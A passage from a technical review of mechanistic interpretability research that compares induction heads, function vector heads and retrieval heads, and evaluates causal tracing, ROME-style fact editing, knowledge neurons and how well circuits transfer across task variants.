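The other measure, token-loss difference, gave the opposite result. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced it more than removing FV heads did, although this gap narrowed as models grew. Olsson and colleagues' ablations and Yin and Steinhardt's are therefore compatible. The mistake was to treat evidence about one measure as evidence about the other. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split between the two measures in three newly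 trained models. The two with less common architectures relied more on induction heads than the standard one did.

The comparison gives FV heads one advantage, because they were both identified and tested on few-shot prompts, although the tasks differed. Induction heads were identified on random tokens and then tested on few-shot prompts, which is a much bigger step. This difference makes the success of FV heads less surprising, but it isn't enough to defend the claim that induction heads drive few-shot learning.

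The exclusion rule also leaves open whether the heads with high scores on both measures help by copying or by carrying information about the task. Sparing them from ablation shows only that the remaining induction heads are dispensable. The same problem arises with other classifications of heads. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that ablating the top induction heads also removes heads that rank highly for recognizing the task.

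### What induction heads are needed for

Induction heads are still essential for the kind of copying used to identify them. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from *concept induction heads*, which copy the meaning of whole words. In Llama-2-7B, ablating the token heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense but left translation intact. Ablating the concept heads impaired the model's ability to translate and to produce synonyms and antonyms, but left literal copying intact. Two other models behaved similarly, but the results of ablating token heads in Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

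Without its top 32 token heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have repeated exactly. Llama-3-8B, given a Python loop to copy, wrote an equivalent one-line version. So looser matching of the kind Olsson and colleagues proposed exists, but mostly in different heads from those that copy random tokens.

Models can also rely on induction heads for in-context learning when a task is close enough to the one used to find those heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences whose structure they had to learn from the prompt. Ablating all the induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance. A 3-billion-parameter model remained above chance but did far worse than before, while ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

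### How one kind of head turns into the other

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through training in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector (FV) heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became strong FV heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their FV scores rose, but no head changed from an FV head to an induction head.

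They suggest two explanations. Induction may help the model develop the more complex FV mechanism, which then replaces it. Or FV heads may combine induction with something else, so their induction scores fall as their attention spreads over more uses. They think their own ablations weaken the second explanation, because FV heads with low induction scores matter a great deal. The first explanation does not easily explain FV heads that never had high induction scores.

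Following heads through training can't show whether the early induction stage is necessary, so Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) suppressed copying during training in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same text. For the second, called Hapax, they ignored the loss on the 31.7% of tokens that an induction head could have predicted, so training did little to reward copying. Hapax's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, and it had fewer and weaker induction heads.

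Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 few-shot tasks that require something other than copying, such as naming a country's capital. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. A second version of the test excluded examples that contained the right answer.

| Average accuracy on 34 tasks | Ordinary model | Hapax |
|---|---|---|
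| Standard examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Right answer never among the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Few-shot learning therefore developed with much less copying, and it began at about the same point in training. FV heads still formed in Hapax and still mattered for these tasks. These results count against the idea that a sudden burst of induction heads has to come before few-shot learning. They don't rule out a smaller contribution from induction heads, because Hapax did develop some. Accuracy was low in both models, and the main results come from one training run of each.

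The experiment also suggests that the jump Olsson and colleagues observed mainly reflects the model learning to copy. Hapax's token-loss difference got worse during training even though its few-shot accuracy held up. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that copying can't predict, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden jump, and its token-loss difference was statistically indistinguishable from Hapax's.

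### Whether function vector heads carry over

FV heads transfer better to few-shot tasks, but the information they carry depends on the prompt. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations, including antonyms, in four models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. They presented each relation in English, in French or Spanish, and as multiple-choice questions.

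Patching between formats kept identifying the same FV heads, so the location carried over. However, the antonym vector from open-ended prompts was nearly at right angles to the one from multiple-choice prompts, which means that the two had almost nothing in common. Opiełka and colleagues added each vector to a prompt in Llama-3.1-70B that asked about "salty":

- The vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points.
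- The vector from French prompts promoted the beginnings of French antonyms.
- The vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

The last vector evidently carried both the relation and the layout of the answer. Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose output stays similar for one relation in every format. Vectors from these heads promoted "sweet" in all three cases. Across the experiments, however, they usually had a smaller effect than function vectors when the formats matched. In each model, at most four of the top 20 of these heads were also among the top 20 function vector heads.

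A head can even help on one task and hurt on another. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models prompts in which a hidden rule assigns pairs of digits to A or B. Among heads sensitive to the examples, one group supported the right label and another suppressed it. Removing the suppressing group raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one setting, the two groups' effects canceled out almost exactly, so a researcher who ablated both together would have concluded that neither did anything.

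Wang then tested the Pythia-410M head groups on other tasks. One group of six heads, which suppressed the right label on one of the rule tasks, supported the right answer on antonyms, where ablating the group lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56. On country capitals, the group still worked against the right answer. Low accuracy weakens the evidence for the heads' roles on the rule tasks, since the models chose between two labels and got only 55% to 61% right to begin with. Wang also selected candidate heads by a different method from Todd and colleagues, so the two sets of heads may differ.

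### Retrieval heads

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) scored attention heads using the *needle-in-a-haystack test*, in which a model answers a question about a sentence hidden in a long, unrelated text. One such sentence is about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. A head counts as copying a token if its strongest attention is on that token in the hidden sentence when the model writes the same token in its answer. The head's *retrieval score* is the share of the hidden sentence's tokens that it copies in this way.

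In every model tested, only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a *retrieval head*. Ablating the 50 highest-scoring heads brought every model's score on the test below 50 out of 100, while ablating random heads had much less effect. A model without its retrieval heads still wrote fluently but invented an answer.

Wu and colleagues ran two kinds of transfer test on Mistral-7B-Instruct:

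- **Questions about recent news articles.** The answers were in the text and too new for the model to know. Ablating retrieval heads lowered the F1 score, which measures overlap with the right answer, by up to 23.1%. Ablating random heads had no significant effect.
- **Reasoning and knowledge questions.** When the model answered directly, ablating retrieval heads made little difference. When it reasoned step by step, performance dropped considerably, and the model often overlooked important information in the question.

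Wu and colleagues suggest that direct answers come mainly from knowledge stored in the MLP blocks, while step-by-step reasoning has to keep referring back to the question. The longer output may also matter because it gives the ablation more chances to cause an error, as *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) notes about a similar result for visual retrieval heads. Either way, the heads matter for much more than finding hidden sentences. But both the needle test and the news questions reward copying an answer from the text, so neither shows what happens when the relevant passage is worded differently from the answer.

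### Retrieval heads from realistic questions

In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) dropped the requirement that a head copy text. Their score measures how strongly a head attends from the words of a question to the passages that contain the evidence. They applied it to 70 questions about long chat histories from the LongMemEval benchmark and named the highest-scoring heads QRHeads.

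QRHeads were identified using realistic questions, and the original retrieval heads using the needle-in-a-haystack test. In Llama-3.1-8B, only eight of the top 32 QRHeads were also among the top 32 original heads. Ablating the QRHeads caused almost complete failure on the needle test, much more damage than ablating the heads found on that test.

Zhang and colleagues had changed both the score and the data, so they also tested the two changes separately. They used the attention of 16 heads at a time to rank passages by relevance, on LongMemEval and on BEIR, a collection of search tasks. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

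| Basis for choosing the heads | BEIR ranking score | LongMemEval recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 37.5 | 59.8 |
| Copying, needle test | 43.4 | 81.5 |
| Attention from the question, needle test | 46.8 | 83.4 |
| Attention from the question, LongMemEval | 47.1 | 85.6 |

The new score accounted for most of the improvement over the original heads on BEIR, while the score and the data contributed about equally on LongMemEval. A narrow definition of what a head does can therefore be a bigger problem than using a narrow task to find it.

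Although the 70 questions each needed only one piece of evidence, the QRHeads also worked on questions that needed several and on claims about whole books. Llama-3.1-8B performed more than 10% better when given only the passages the heads ranked highest than when given the full text. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed no such gain on the book claims.

Ranking passages by a head's attention doesn't show that the model depends on that head to answer. The ablation evidence for QRHeads comes from the needle test, so it is less certain that models need them for realistic tasks than that they are useful for search. Zhang and colleagues tested only English and say they don't fully understand why the heads work.

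### Heads that change from token to token

A fixed list of retrieval heads averages over many tokens. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, instead identified the heads that were copying at each step of an answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads were active at a typical step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads were active at least once. Ablating the heads active at each step reduced performance far more than ablating the same number from the fixed list. This held on the needle test and, with a looser definition of retrieval, on questions that require combining several facts.

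This comparison is somewhat biased against the fixed list. On the needle test, Lin and colleagues let the model produce each token, then chose as active the heads that had attended to it. The ablation therefore removed exactly the heads that had attended to the model's answer.

The fixed list also covers more than the count of 238 suggests. The average overlap between the active heads and the top 20 on the list was 0.35. With 13 active heads, that would mean eight or nine of them were on the list. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that 12 heads in a version of Llama-2-7B were active in every context, while weaker ones were active only in some. When Lin and colleagues used the two kinds of selection to find relevant passages, choosing heads at each step worked better in four of five models, but the advantage was tiny in two of those four.

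Other recent work divides retrieval by how the model must use the information. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) ranks heads separately for gathering many items at once and for finding the next item in a list. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes heads that connect a model's reasoning to its output in a particular language. With 25 of these heads ablated, a model correctly calculated the answer −9 but couldn't pick the matching option from the prompt. Ablating 25 ordinary retrieval heads did not cause such failures.

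## Factual recall: where facts are found and where edits work

Retrieval heads find information that is already in the prompt. When a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", the answer has to come from the model's weights instead. Knowing which weights store a fact might let researchers correct it without retraining the model. For this to work more generally, the location found using short factual sentences has to carry over to other kinds of knowledge, and the weights that matter for recalling a fact have to be good ones to edit.

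### Causal tracing on one prompt

*Causal tracing*, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, is a form of activation patching that uses random noise instead of a second prompt. On the Space Needle prompt, it goes like this:

1. Run the prompt normally and save every internal state. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%.
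2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.1%.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but overwrite the state at one token and one layer with its saved value. Measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.
4. Do the same for every other token and layer.

(The probabilities come from *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, by Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), a later test of the method.)

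Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state recovered up to 8.7 of those points, with the largest recovery at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, such as the "le" of "Needle". At that token, restoring the output of MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Researchers usually restore several neighboring layers together because one block adds so little. A second site, in the last layers at the end of the prompt, depended more on attention. This was unsurprising because the model produces its answer there.

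In a further test, they fixed the MLP blocks at the last subject token to their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, so those layers must act through the MLP blocks above them.

Meng and colleagues inferred from this that middle-layer MLP blocks store facts. They proposed that these blocks take in a representation of the subject and output its properties, which attention heads then copy to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP blocks could store any fact equally well.

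### How a ROME edit works

To test the inference, Meng and colleagues tried to rewrite facts at the site they had found. Their method, *Rank-One Model Editing* (ROME), changes one weight matrix, W, in one MLP block. It treats W as a lookup table that turns a *key* vector for the subject into a *value* vector for what the model knows about it. (These keys have nothing to do with the ones in attention.) Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

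1. **Find the key, k\*.** This is the activity that enters W at the last subject token, averaged over short random texts that end with "Space Needle".
2. **Find the new value, v\*.** An optimizer searches for an output that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages other changes to what the model takes the Space Needle to be.
3. **Change the matrix** so that k\* now produces v\*:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

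Here C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes in proportion to (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which should be small if the subjects that k and k\* represent have little in common.

Meng and colleagues made 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, each inserting a false fact. The new answer became more probable than the old one on essentially all of the edited prompts and on 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, where the answer should not have changed, the true answer was still more probable than the false one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. A successor method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

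The edits also seemed to confirm where facts are stored. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at many combinations of layer and token, it worked best at the subject's last token, and edits carried over to paraphrases best around layer 18, close to where tracing effects peaked. They concluded that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

But their own conjecture weakens that conclusion, because if any middle block can hold any fact, an edit should succeed in any of them, wherever the original fact is stored.

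### Comparing tracing with edits, fact by fact

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues made the comparison for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They measured the tracing effect at nine layers and tried a separate ROME edit at each. They scored an edit by how much of the possible rise in the false answer's probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

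If tracing shows where to edit, edits should score higher at layers with a larger tracing effect. At layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. Tracing located many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that ROME and MEMIT change, yet edits at layer 6 had an average score of 99%.

Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained.

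| Predictor of edit success | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The choice of layer explains 94.7% of the variation in ROME's scores, and tracing adds 0.1 percentage points. These numbers partly reflect how well ROME works, since it scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last. The last layer therefore probably accounts for most of the 94.7%, and little variation was left for tracing to explain.

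That can't be the whole explanation, because the result held when edit success varied more. Hase and colleagues suspected that tracing might suit a different kind of edit, so they tried four variants of the problem. The original task was to make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden instead of Spain. The variants were:

- **Tracing reversal:** make the model give whatever answer it gave when noise hid the subject.
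- **Fact erasure:** make "Spain" less probable.
- **Fact amplification:** make "Spain" more probable.
- **Fact forcing:** make the model answer "Spain" even when noise hides the subject.

They ran all five problems with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success. Much of the variation remained unexplained, but adding the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most for fact forcing with fine-tuning, and fact forcing was the problem designed to resemble tracing most closely. Even in that case, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. The finding also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and for other measures of success, including success on paraphrases.

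Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where the model's internal states carry information about a fact, while editing shows where a change can alter the answer. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model builds up over many others. They write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", which is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture.

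Tracing can still help with editing, as Hase and colleagues point out. It drew attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better than at other tokens. It also suggested a role for MLP blocks, but attention can show large tracing effects too, and only editing experiments showed that MLP weights are the better target. Both points are based on averages, and Hase and colleagues did not test whether tracing predicts the best token to edit for an individual fact.

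Researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) applies it to six models before editing them. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing layers chosen by tracing did slightly better than editing the last three layers on four of five measures, but the last layers are a weak baseline. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that the best layers to edit only partly overlapped with the tracing site, so they chose layers by trying edits at them.

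### From facts to common sense

A factual statement like "The Space Needle is in Seattle" has one subject and one right answer, but common sense can allow several right answers. An apple, for example, can be red or green but not transparent. In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) traced how GPT-2 models classify statements such as "A man swallows a paintball" as plausible or implausible.

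Before fine-tuning on the task, GPT-2 XL got 51.3% of the judgments right, about chance, and no part of the model stood out in tracing. After fine-tuning, it got 77.1% right and tracing showed clear sites. The sites may therefore be partly a product of fine-tuning.

Gupta and colleagues added noise to the subject, the verb or the object in turn. Each time, early MLP layers mattered at the last token of the word they had corrupted. They then used MEMIT to correct the model's mistakes at each of these tokens. These are the results for GPT-2 XL on one of their two datasets, where the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) was 76.5 before editing:

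| Word | Layer with the largest tracing effect | Layers edited | F1 after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 5 | 1–5 | 84.7 |
| Verb | 5 | 6–8 | 91.9 |
| Object | 12 | 3–5 | 86.7 |

They had chosen which layers to edit by testing different options on separate data. For objects, the chosen layers came well before the layer where tracing peaked, which fits what Hase and colleagues found for facts. The best word to edit also changed with the dataset. On the second dataset, editing the object worked best and editing the verb worked worst.

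MLP blocks were therefore important for common sense as well as factual recall, but the subject did not have the same special importance. These results suggest that the subject stood out in factual tracing partly because Meng and colleagues corrupted only the subject.

The edits carried over only weakly to related statements. Editing the verb corrected 87.9% of a set of statements that the model had originally misjudged. But accuracy on paraphrases of those statements rose only from 33.6% to 37.4%, and accuracy on statements about the underlying reasons did not improve. Editing other words raised accuracy on paraphrases somewhat more, to as much as 47.9%.

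### Several mechanisms behind one fact

Like other forms of activation patching, causal tracing doesn't detect components whose output is the same in the clean and noised runs. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the noise is added only to the subject, "The Colosseum", so causal tracing misses any component that depends only on the words "country of".

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, looked for such components, mainly in Pythia-2.8B. They used *direct logit attribution*, which converts a component's output into its direct effect on the logit of each possible answer. For attention heads, they also separated the effect of attending to the subject from the effect of attending to the *relation*, the words that state what the prompt asks for. Four mechanisms contributed to the answer:

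- **Subject heads** attend to "Colosseum" and promote facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- **Relation heads** attend to "country of" and promote many countries, with no preference for the right one.
- **Mixed heads** attend to both and do both jobs.
- **MLP blocks at the last token** also promote countries in general.

"Italy" scores highest because both sources support it, while "Rome" and "Spain" each get support from only one. Most of these mechanisms can't produce the right answer alone.

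Some of the heads keep their role when the question changes, even if that role doesn't help answer the new question. A subject head that promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan still does so when the prompt asks for his country. Head 13.31, a relation head, matters for questions about both sports and countries. The additive account applies to a range of relations, but the dataset was small, handwritten, and limited to prompts where the right answer was among the model's top ten. Preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

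Chughtai and colleagues make a related criticism of the indirect object circuit. Because researchers measured the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", they explained how it chooses between two names but not how it predicts that a name should come next.

### Knowledge neurons and token patterns

The claim that a handful of MLP neurons store each fact is more ambitious than Meng and colleagues' claim. Dai and colleagues had used gradients to find two to five of these *knowledge neurons* per fact, and reported that suppressing them made the right answer less probable. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search on the agreement between a noun and words like "this" or "those", which isn't a fact about the world.

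The search worked just as well for grammar as for facts. In BERT, one neuron stood out for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Grammar neurons were about as concentrated as fact neurons and sat in the same upper layers. This resembles Li and Subramani's finding that unrelated tasks share many MLP blocks, though here the particular neurons differ.

The plural neuron seems to track which words tend to appear together rather than the exact rules of grammar. Suppressing it also made "scattered" less likely. That word occurs more often with plurals, but "scattered rioting" is grammatical too. Suppressing these neurons changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right and wrong word. For facts, edits to knowledge neurons succeeded 1.7% to 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

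ROME was far more reliable on the edited prompt, but Niu and colleagues found that its edits often didn't carry over to related prompts. After they edited GPT-2 XL to give Rome as Canada's capital, it completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still treated Rome as the capital of Italy when the prompt began with "Rome". After they replaced the dentist with a lawyer as the person who treats a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

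They conclude that MLP weights hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. The toothache example is good evidence for that, and the failure is unsurprising given how ROME works, since "tooth pain" produces a different key. The reversed sentence is weaker evidence against storage, because a weight matrix could store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" as a one-way association. Meng and colleagues had already reported that each direction needs its own edit, and Chughtai and colleagues argue that models look facts up in one direction only. Whether a one-way association counts as knowledge depends on the definition, but it limits what an edit there can achieve.

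Niu and colleagues also found that the two separate sites in Meng and colleagues' traces were hard to see for grammar and for many individual facts.

### Other relations, wordings and languages

Newer studies mostly support the claim that the last subject token is one place where factual recall happens, but they give much less support to the idea that recall always happens at the same layer or follows a single route.

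The clearest evidence on different relations concerns facts that change over time. "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should lead to "Real Madrid", but with 2020 the answer is "Juventus". Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that the year affects the answer in two ways:

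- **Through the subject.** "Ronaldo" takes in the year in early-to-middle layers. Patching the state at its last token from a 2010 prompt into a 2020 prompt favors "Real Madrid" and leaves his teams from other years largely unaffected.
- **Directly.** The last token of the prompt attends to the year from the middle layers onward, and MLP blocks in the upper layers turn that into a preference for one team.

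Niwa and colleagues measured each route separately by blocking attention to the year from everywhere except one of these positions. The two effects were roughly additive, and the models used both routes for most questions. The balance depended on the relation. For political and other positions held, the subject route supplied 64% to 75% of the combined effect in all four models, but for sports teams it supplied only 20% to 46%. An analysis limited to the last subject token would therefore explain most of the effect for positions held but less than half for sports teams. The study covered only English prompts that begin with the year.

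The order in which information takes effect seems to generalize better than the route it takes through the model. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) reports that, at the last token, information about the relation starts to control the answer in middle layers, and information about the subject only in late ones. This held in four architectures and on eight families of prompts, including forming plurals. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that an internal state taken from one question could restore a model's ability to answer another. In Pythia-410M, accuracy was 96.3% with a state from the same fact, 95.1% with one from a different fact, and 92.8% to 94.6% with states from questions about population or currency.

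*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the mechanism for recalling a fact is more concentrated for some relations than others, depending on how specific the relation is. It estimated specificity from the range of possible answers.

Tracing can point to quite different layers when the same fact is reworded. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, traced three sentences in GPT-2 XL that all place the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and got layers 16, 12 and 20. Two sentences about the Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14. These are only a few examples, but they are a problem for a method that has to choose one layer to edit.

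Benz and colleagues also compared an edited fact with an original one. GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and "South" became the leading prediction at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to "Germany", "Germany" was already the leading prediction at layer 24. The edited model processes the new answer differently from the old one, which fits the idea that edits override a fact rather than replace it.

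Where a fact is found seems fairly stable across languages. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) traced facts about cities in four models of 27 billion parameters or more and found them in similar layers regardless of language, with an early site at the subject and a later one where the model retrieves the answer. Facts in similar layers may not use the same weights, but the interventions in *Paths Not Taken* (2025) suggest that models process questions in other languages through a shared set of concepts closest to English.

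It is less clear which kind of component matters most at the subject. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that MLP layers had the larger effect in GPT and Llama models, as usual, but early attention layers did in Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it. Corrupting those attention layers again barely reduced recall, though self-repair or a weak intervention could explain that. Removing their output entirely did support a role for attention. Park and Jo traced the larger Qwen2.5-7B and found that MLP blocks were the main site and early attention a secondary one.

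Park and Jo also tested models that generate text by filling in masked tokens in any order rather than from left to right. The best place to edit was still an early-to-middle MLP block at the last subject token. However, edits failed much more often when the new answer was several tokens long. This weakness is easy to miss on CounterFact, the usual benchmark, because about 98% of its target answers are a single token.

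### Facts as steps in a longer question

Multi-step questions are the clearest case where the site itself changes. To name the capital of the country where the Space Needle is, the model has to recall that the Space Needle is in the United States, then that the capital is Washington. The prompt never names the country, so it has no subject token for the second fact.

*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) found that when a question names the subject of a fact, shallow MLP layers retrieve the fact at the subject's position. When the fact is a later step whose subject the question doesn't name, deeper MLP layers retrieve it at the last token of the prompt. An ordinary edit changes only the shallow layers, so it works when the edited fact is the first step of a longer question but often fails when it is the second.

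A likely reason is that a transformer runs each layer only once per token. By the time it has worked out "United States", the shallow layers have already run. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) describes a model built to pass through the same memory several times, so it can recall the first fact on one pass and the second on the next. Suppressing a fact's main memory site on every pass cut recall to 17% on average, while suppressing it on the first pass alone left recall between 38% and 94%. In that design, one location can serve both steps. An ordinary transformer seems to need the same fact at two depths, so correcting it reliably means editing both.

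## Variants of one task: different circuits or different mechanisms

A model seems to need different circuits to recall a fact directly and to recall it as a later step in answering a longer question. But a circuit search can return different circuits for prompts that the model handles the same way, because more than one small set of connections may be enough to produce the answer.

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether variants of one task more often involve different circuits or different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues found that circuits for variants of one task often fail on each other's prompts, and they conclude that a single task can involve several mechanisms. Makou, Niu and colleagues found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits can look quite different and still perform the same function.

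### Thirty-two variants of four tasks

Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks: the indirect object task, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and *entity binding*, where the model must track which item is in which box. An entity binding prompt might put a fan in box E and a computer in box H, then end with "Box E contains the". The variants change the number of people or items, the wording, the position of the item in question, or the labels ("Person X" instead of a name).

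They ran EAP-IG on each variant in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out tasks that a model couldn't do. Each circuit consists of the top 5% of the model's connections. To decide whether a circuit found on variant i transfers to variant j, they compared it with the circuit found on j itself:

shortfall = f(circuit from j, on prompts from j) − f(circuit from i, on prompts from j)

Here f is faithfulness by the general formula. A small shortfall could arise by chance, because each test set has only 200 prompts, so they estimated a *noise floor* for each variant:

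1. Draw two random samples, with repeats, from the variant's test prompts.
2. Score the variant's own circuit on both samples and record the difference.
3. Do this 2,000 times and take the value that 95% of the differences stay below.

A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors. The median floor was 0.056, and the highest was 0.219. The results for 136 pairs of variants were:

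| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. The largest shortfall that Rai and colleagues highlight is for Qwen2.5-7B on lists of eight items. On questions about the eighth item, the circuit found using those questions has a faithfulness of 0.93, while the circuit found using questions about the first item has a faithfulness of 0.27. The shortfall of 0.66 is three times the highest noise floor.

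The first-item circuit scores 0.80 on its own questions and between 0.68 and 0.89 on questions about items two to seven, so most of the drop comes at the end of the list. All three entity binding pairs that failed in both directions also involve the eighth item. The model may process the last item differently because it comes right before the question, though the experiment doesn't test this.

In the other direction, the eighth-item circuit scores 1.22 on first-item questions, compared with 0.80 for the first-item circuit. This counts as a successful transfer because the criterion only penalizes scores that are too low. A circuit found on eight-item lists also passes on two-item lists, with a faithfulness of 1.98, but a circuit that outscores the model by that much does not describe it well. The original indirect object circuit had the same problem on TripleIO.

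Many of the failures are also small. In both one-way results for addition, the circuit that failed to transfer fell short by about 0.03. In the seven pairs that failed both ways, 11 of the 14 transferred circuits still had a faithfulness of at least 0.60. One of them scored 0.92 and still counts as a failure because the variant's own circuit scored 0.98.

The noise floor also doesn't show how much the score would change if the researchers searched for a circuit again with new prompts, because it is based on resampling the test prompts while keeping the circuit fixed. In GPT-2 small, the passive circuit scored 0.52 on passive sentences, compared with 0.85 for the circuit found on indirect object prompts that name the giver first. One-way transfer may therefore sometimes mean that one search found a better circuit. Rai and colleagues offer two other explanations, that one mechanism includes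 the other or that the two partly overlap, and treat only the seven two-way failures as strong evidence of distinct mechanisms. Three of those seven came from changing names to "Person X", which failed both ways in every model.

### One circuit from two tasks

Rai and colleagues also ran a circuit search on prompts that definitely require different mechanisms. They mixed equal numbers of addition and entity binding prompts, found a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B, and tested it on each task separately.

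| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit and the entity binding circuit are each nearly useless on the other task. The circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks does at least as well on both as the dedicated circuits, and it is no larger than they are. Of its connections, 28% are in both dedicated circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit, and 2% in neither. It looks like parts of two circuits put together rather than a mechanism common to both tasks.

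High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism, or that the model handles every prompt in the dataset the same way. This matters for ordinary datasets too. For example, Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 small uses different signals for the two name orders in the indirect object prompts.

The mixture doesn't have to be even. When indirect object prompts made up 30% of a mixture with repeated sequences in GPT-2 small, the circuit reached 88% of the faithfulness of a dedicated indirect object circuit. Rai and colleagues had enough compute to run exact patching only for this pair of tasks, and it gave a similar result for an even mixture.

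But mixing doesn't always produce a circuit that works on both tasks. With plain EAP, the circuit from the mixture of addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding. The effect appeared in seven of nine task pairs with EAP, and in all ten pairs tested with EAP-IG.

### Grouping the prompts before the search

The remedy that Rai and colleagues propose is to sort the prompts into groups first and find a circuit for each group. In their version, the sorting uses the attribution scores that the search already calculates:

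1. Score every connection on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Group prompts whose sets are similar, using a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Find a circuit for each group in the usual way.

In all three models, the method divided mixtures of different tasks into groups that each contained prompts from only one task. It also put the two variants in different groups in all seven pairs where transfer had failed in both directions. In GPT-2 small, it split the indirect object prompts roughly by name order, as Franco and colleagues' method had, but in the two larger models it put both name orders in the same group.

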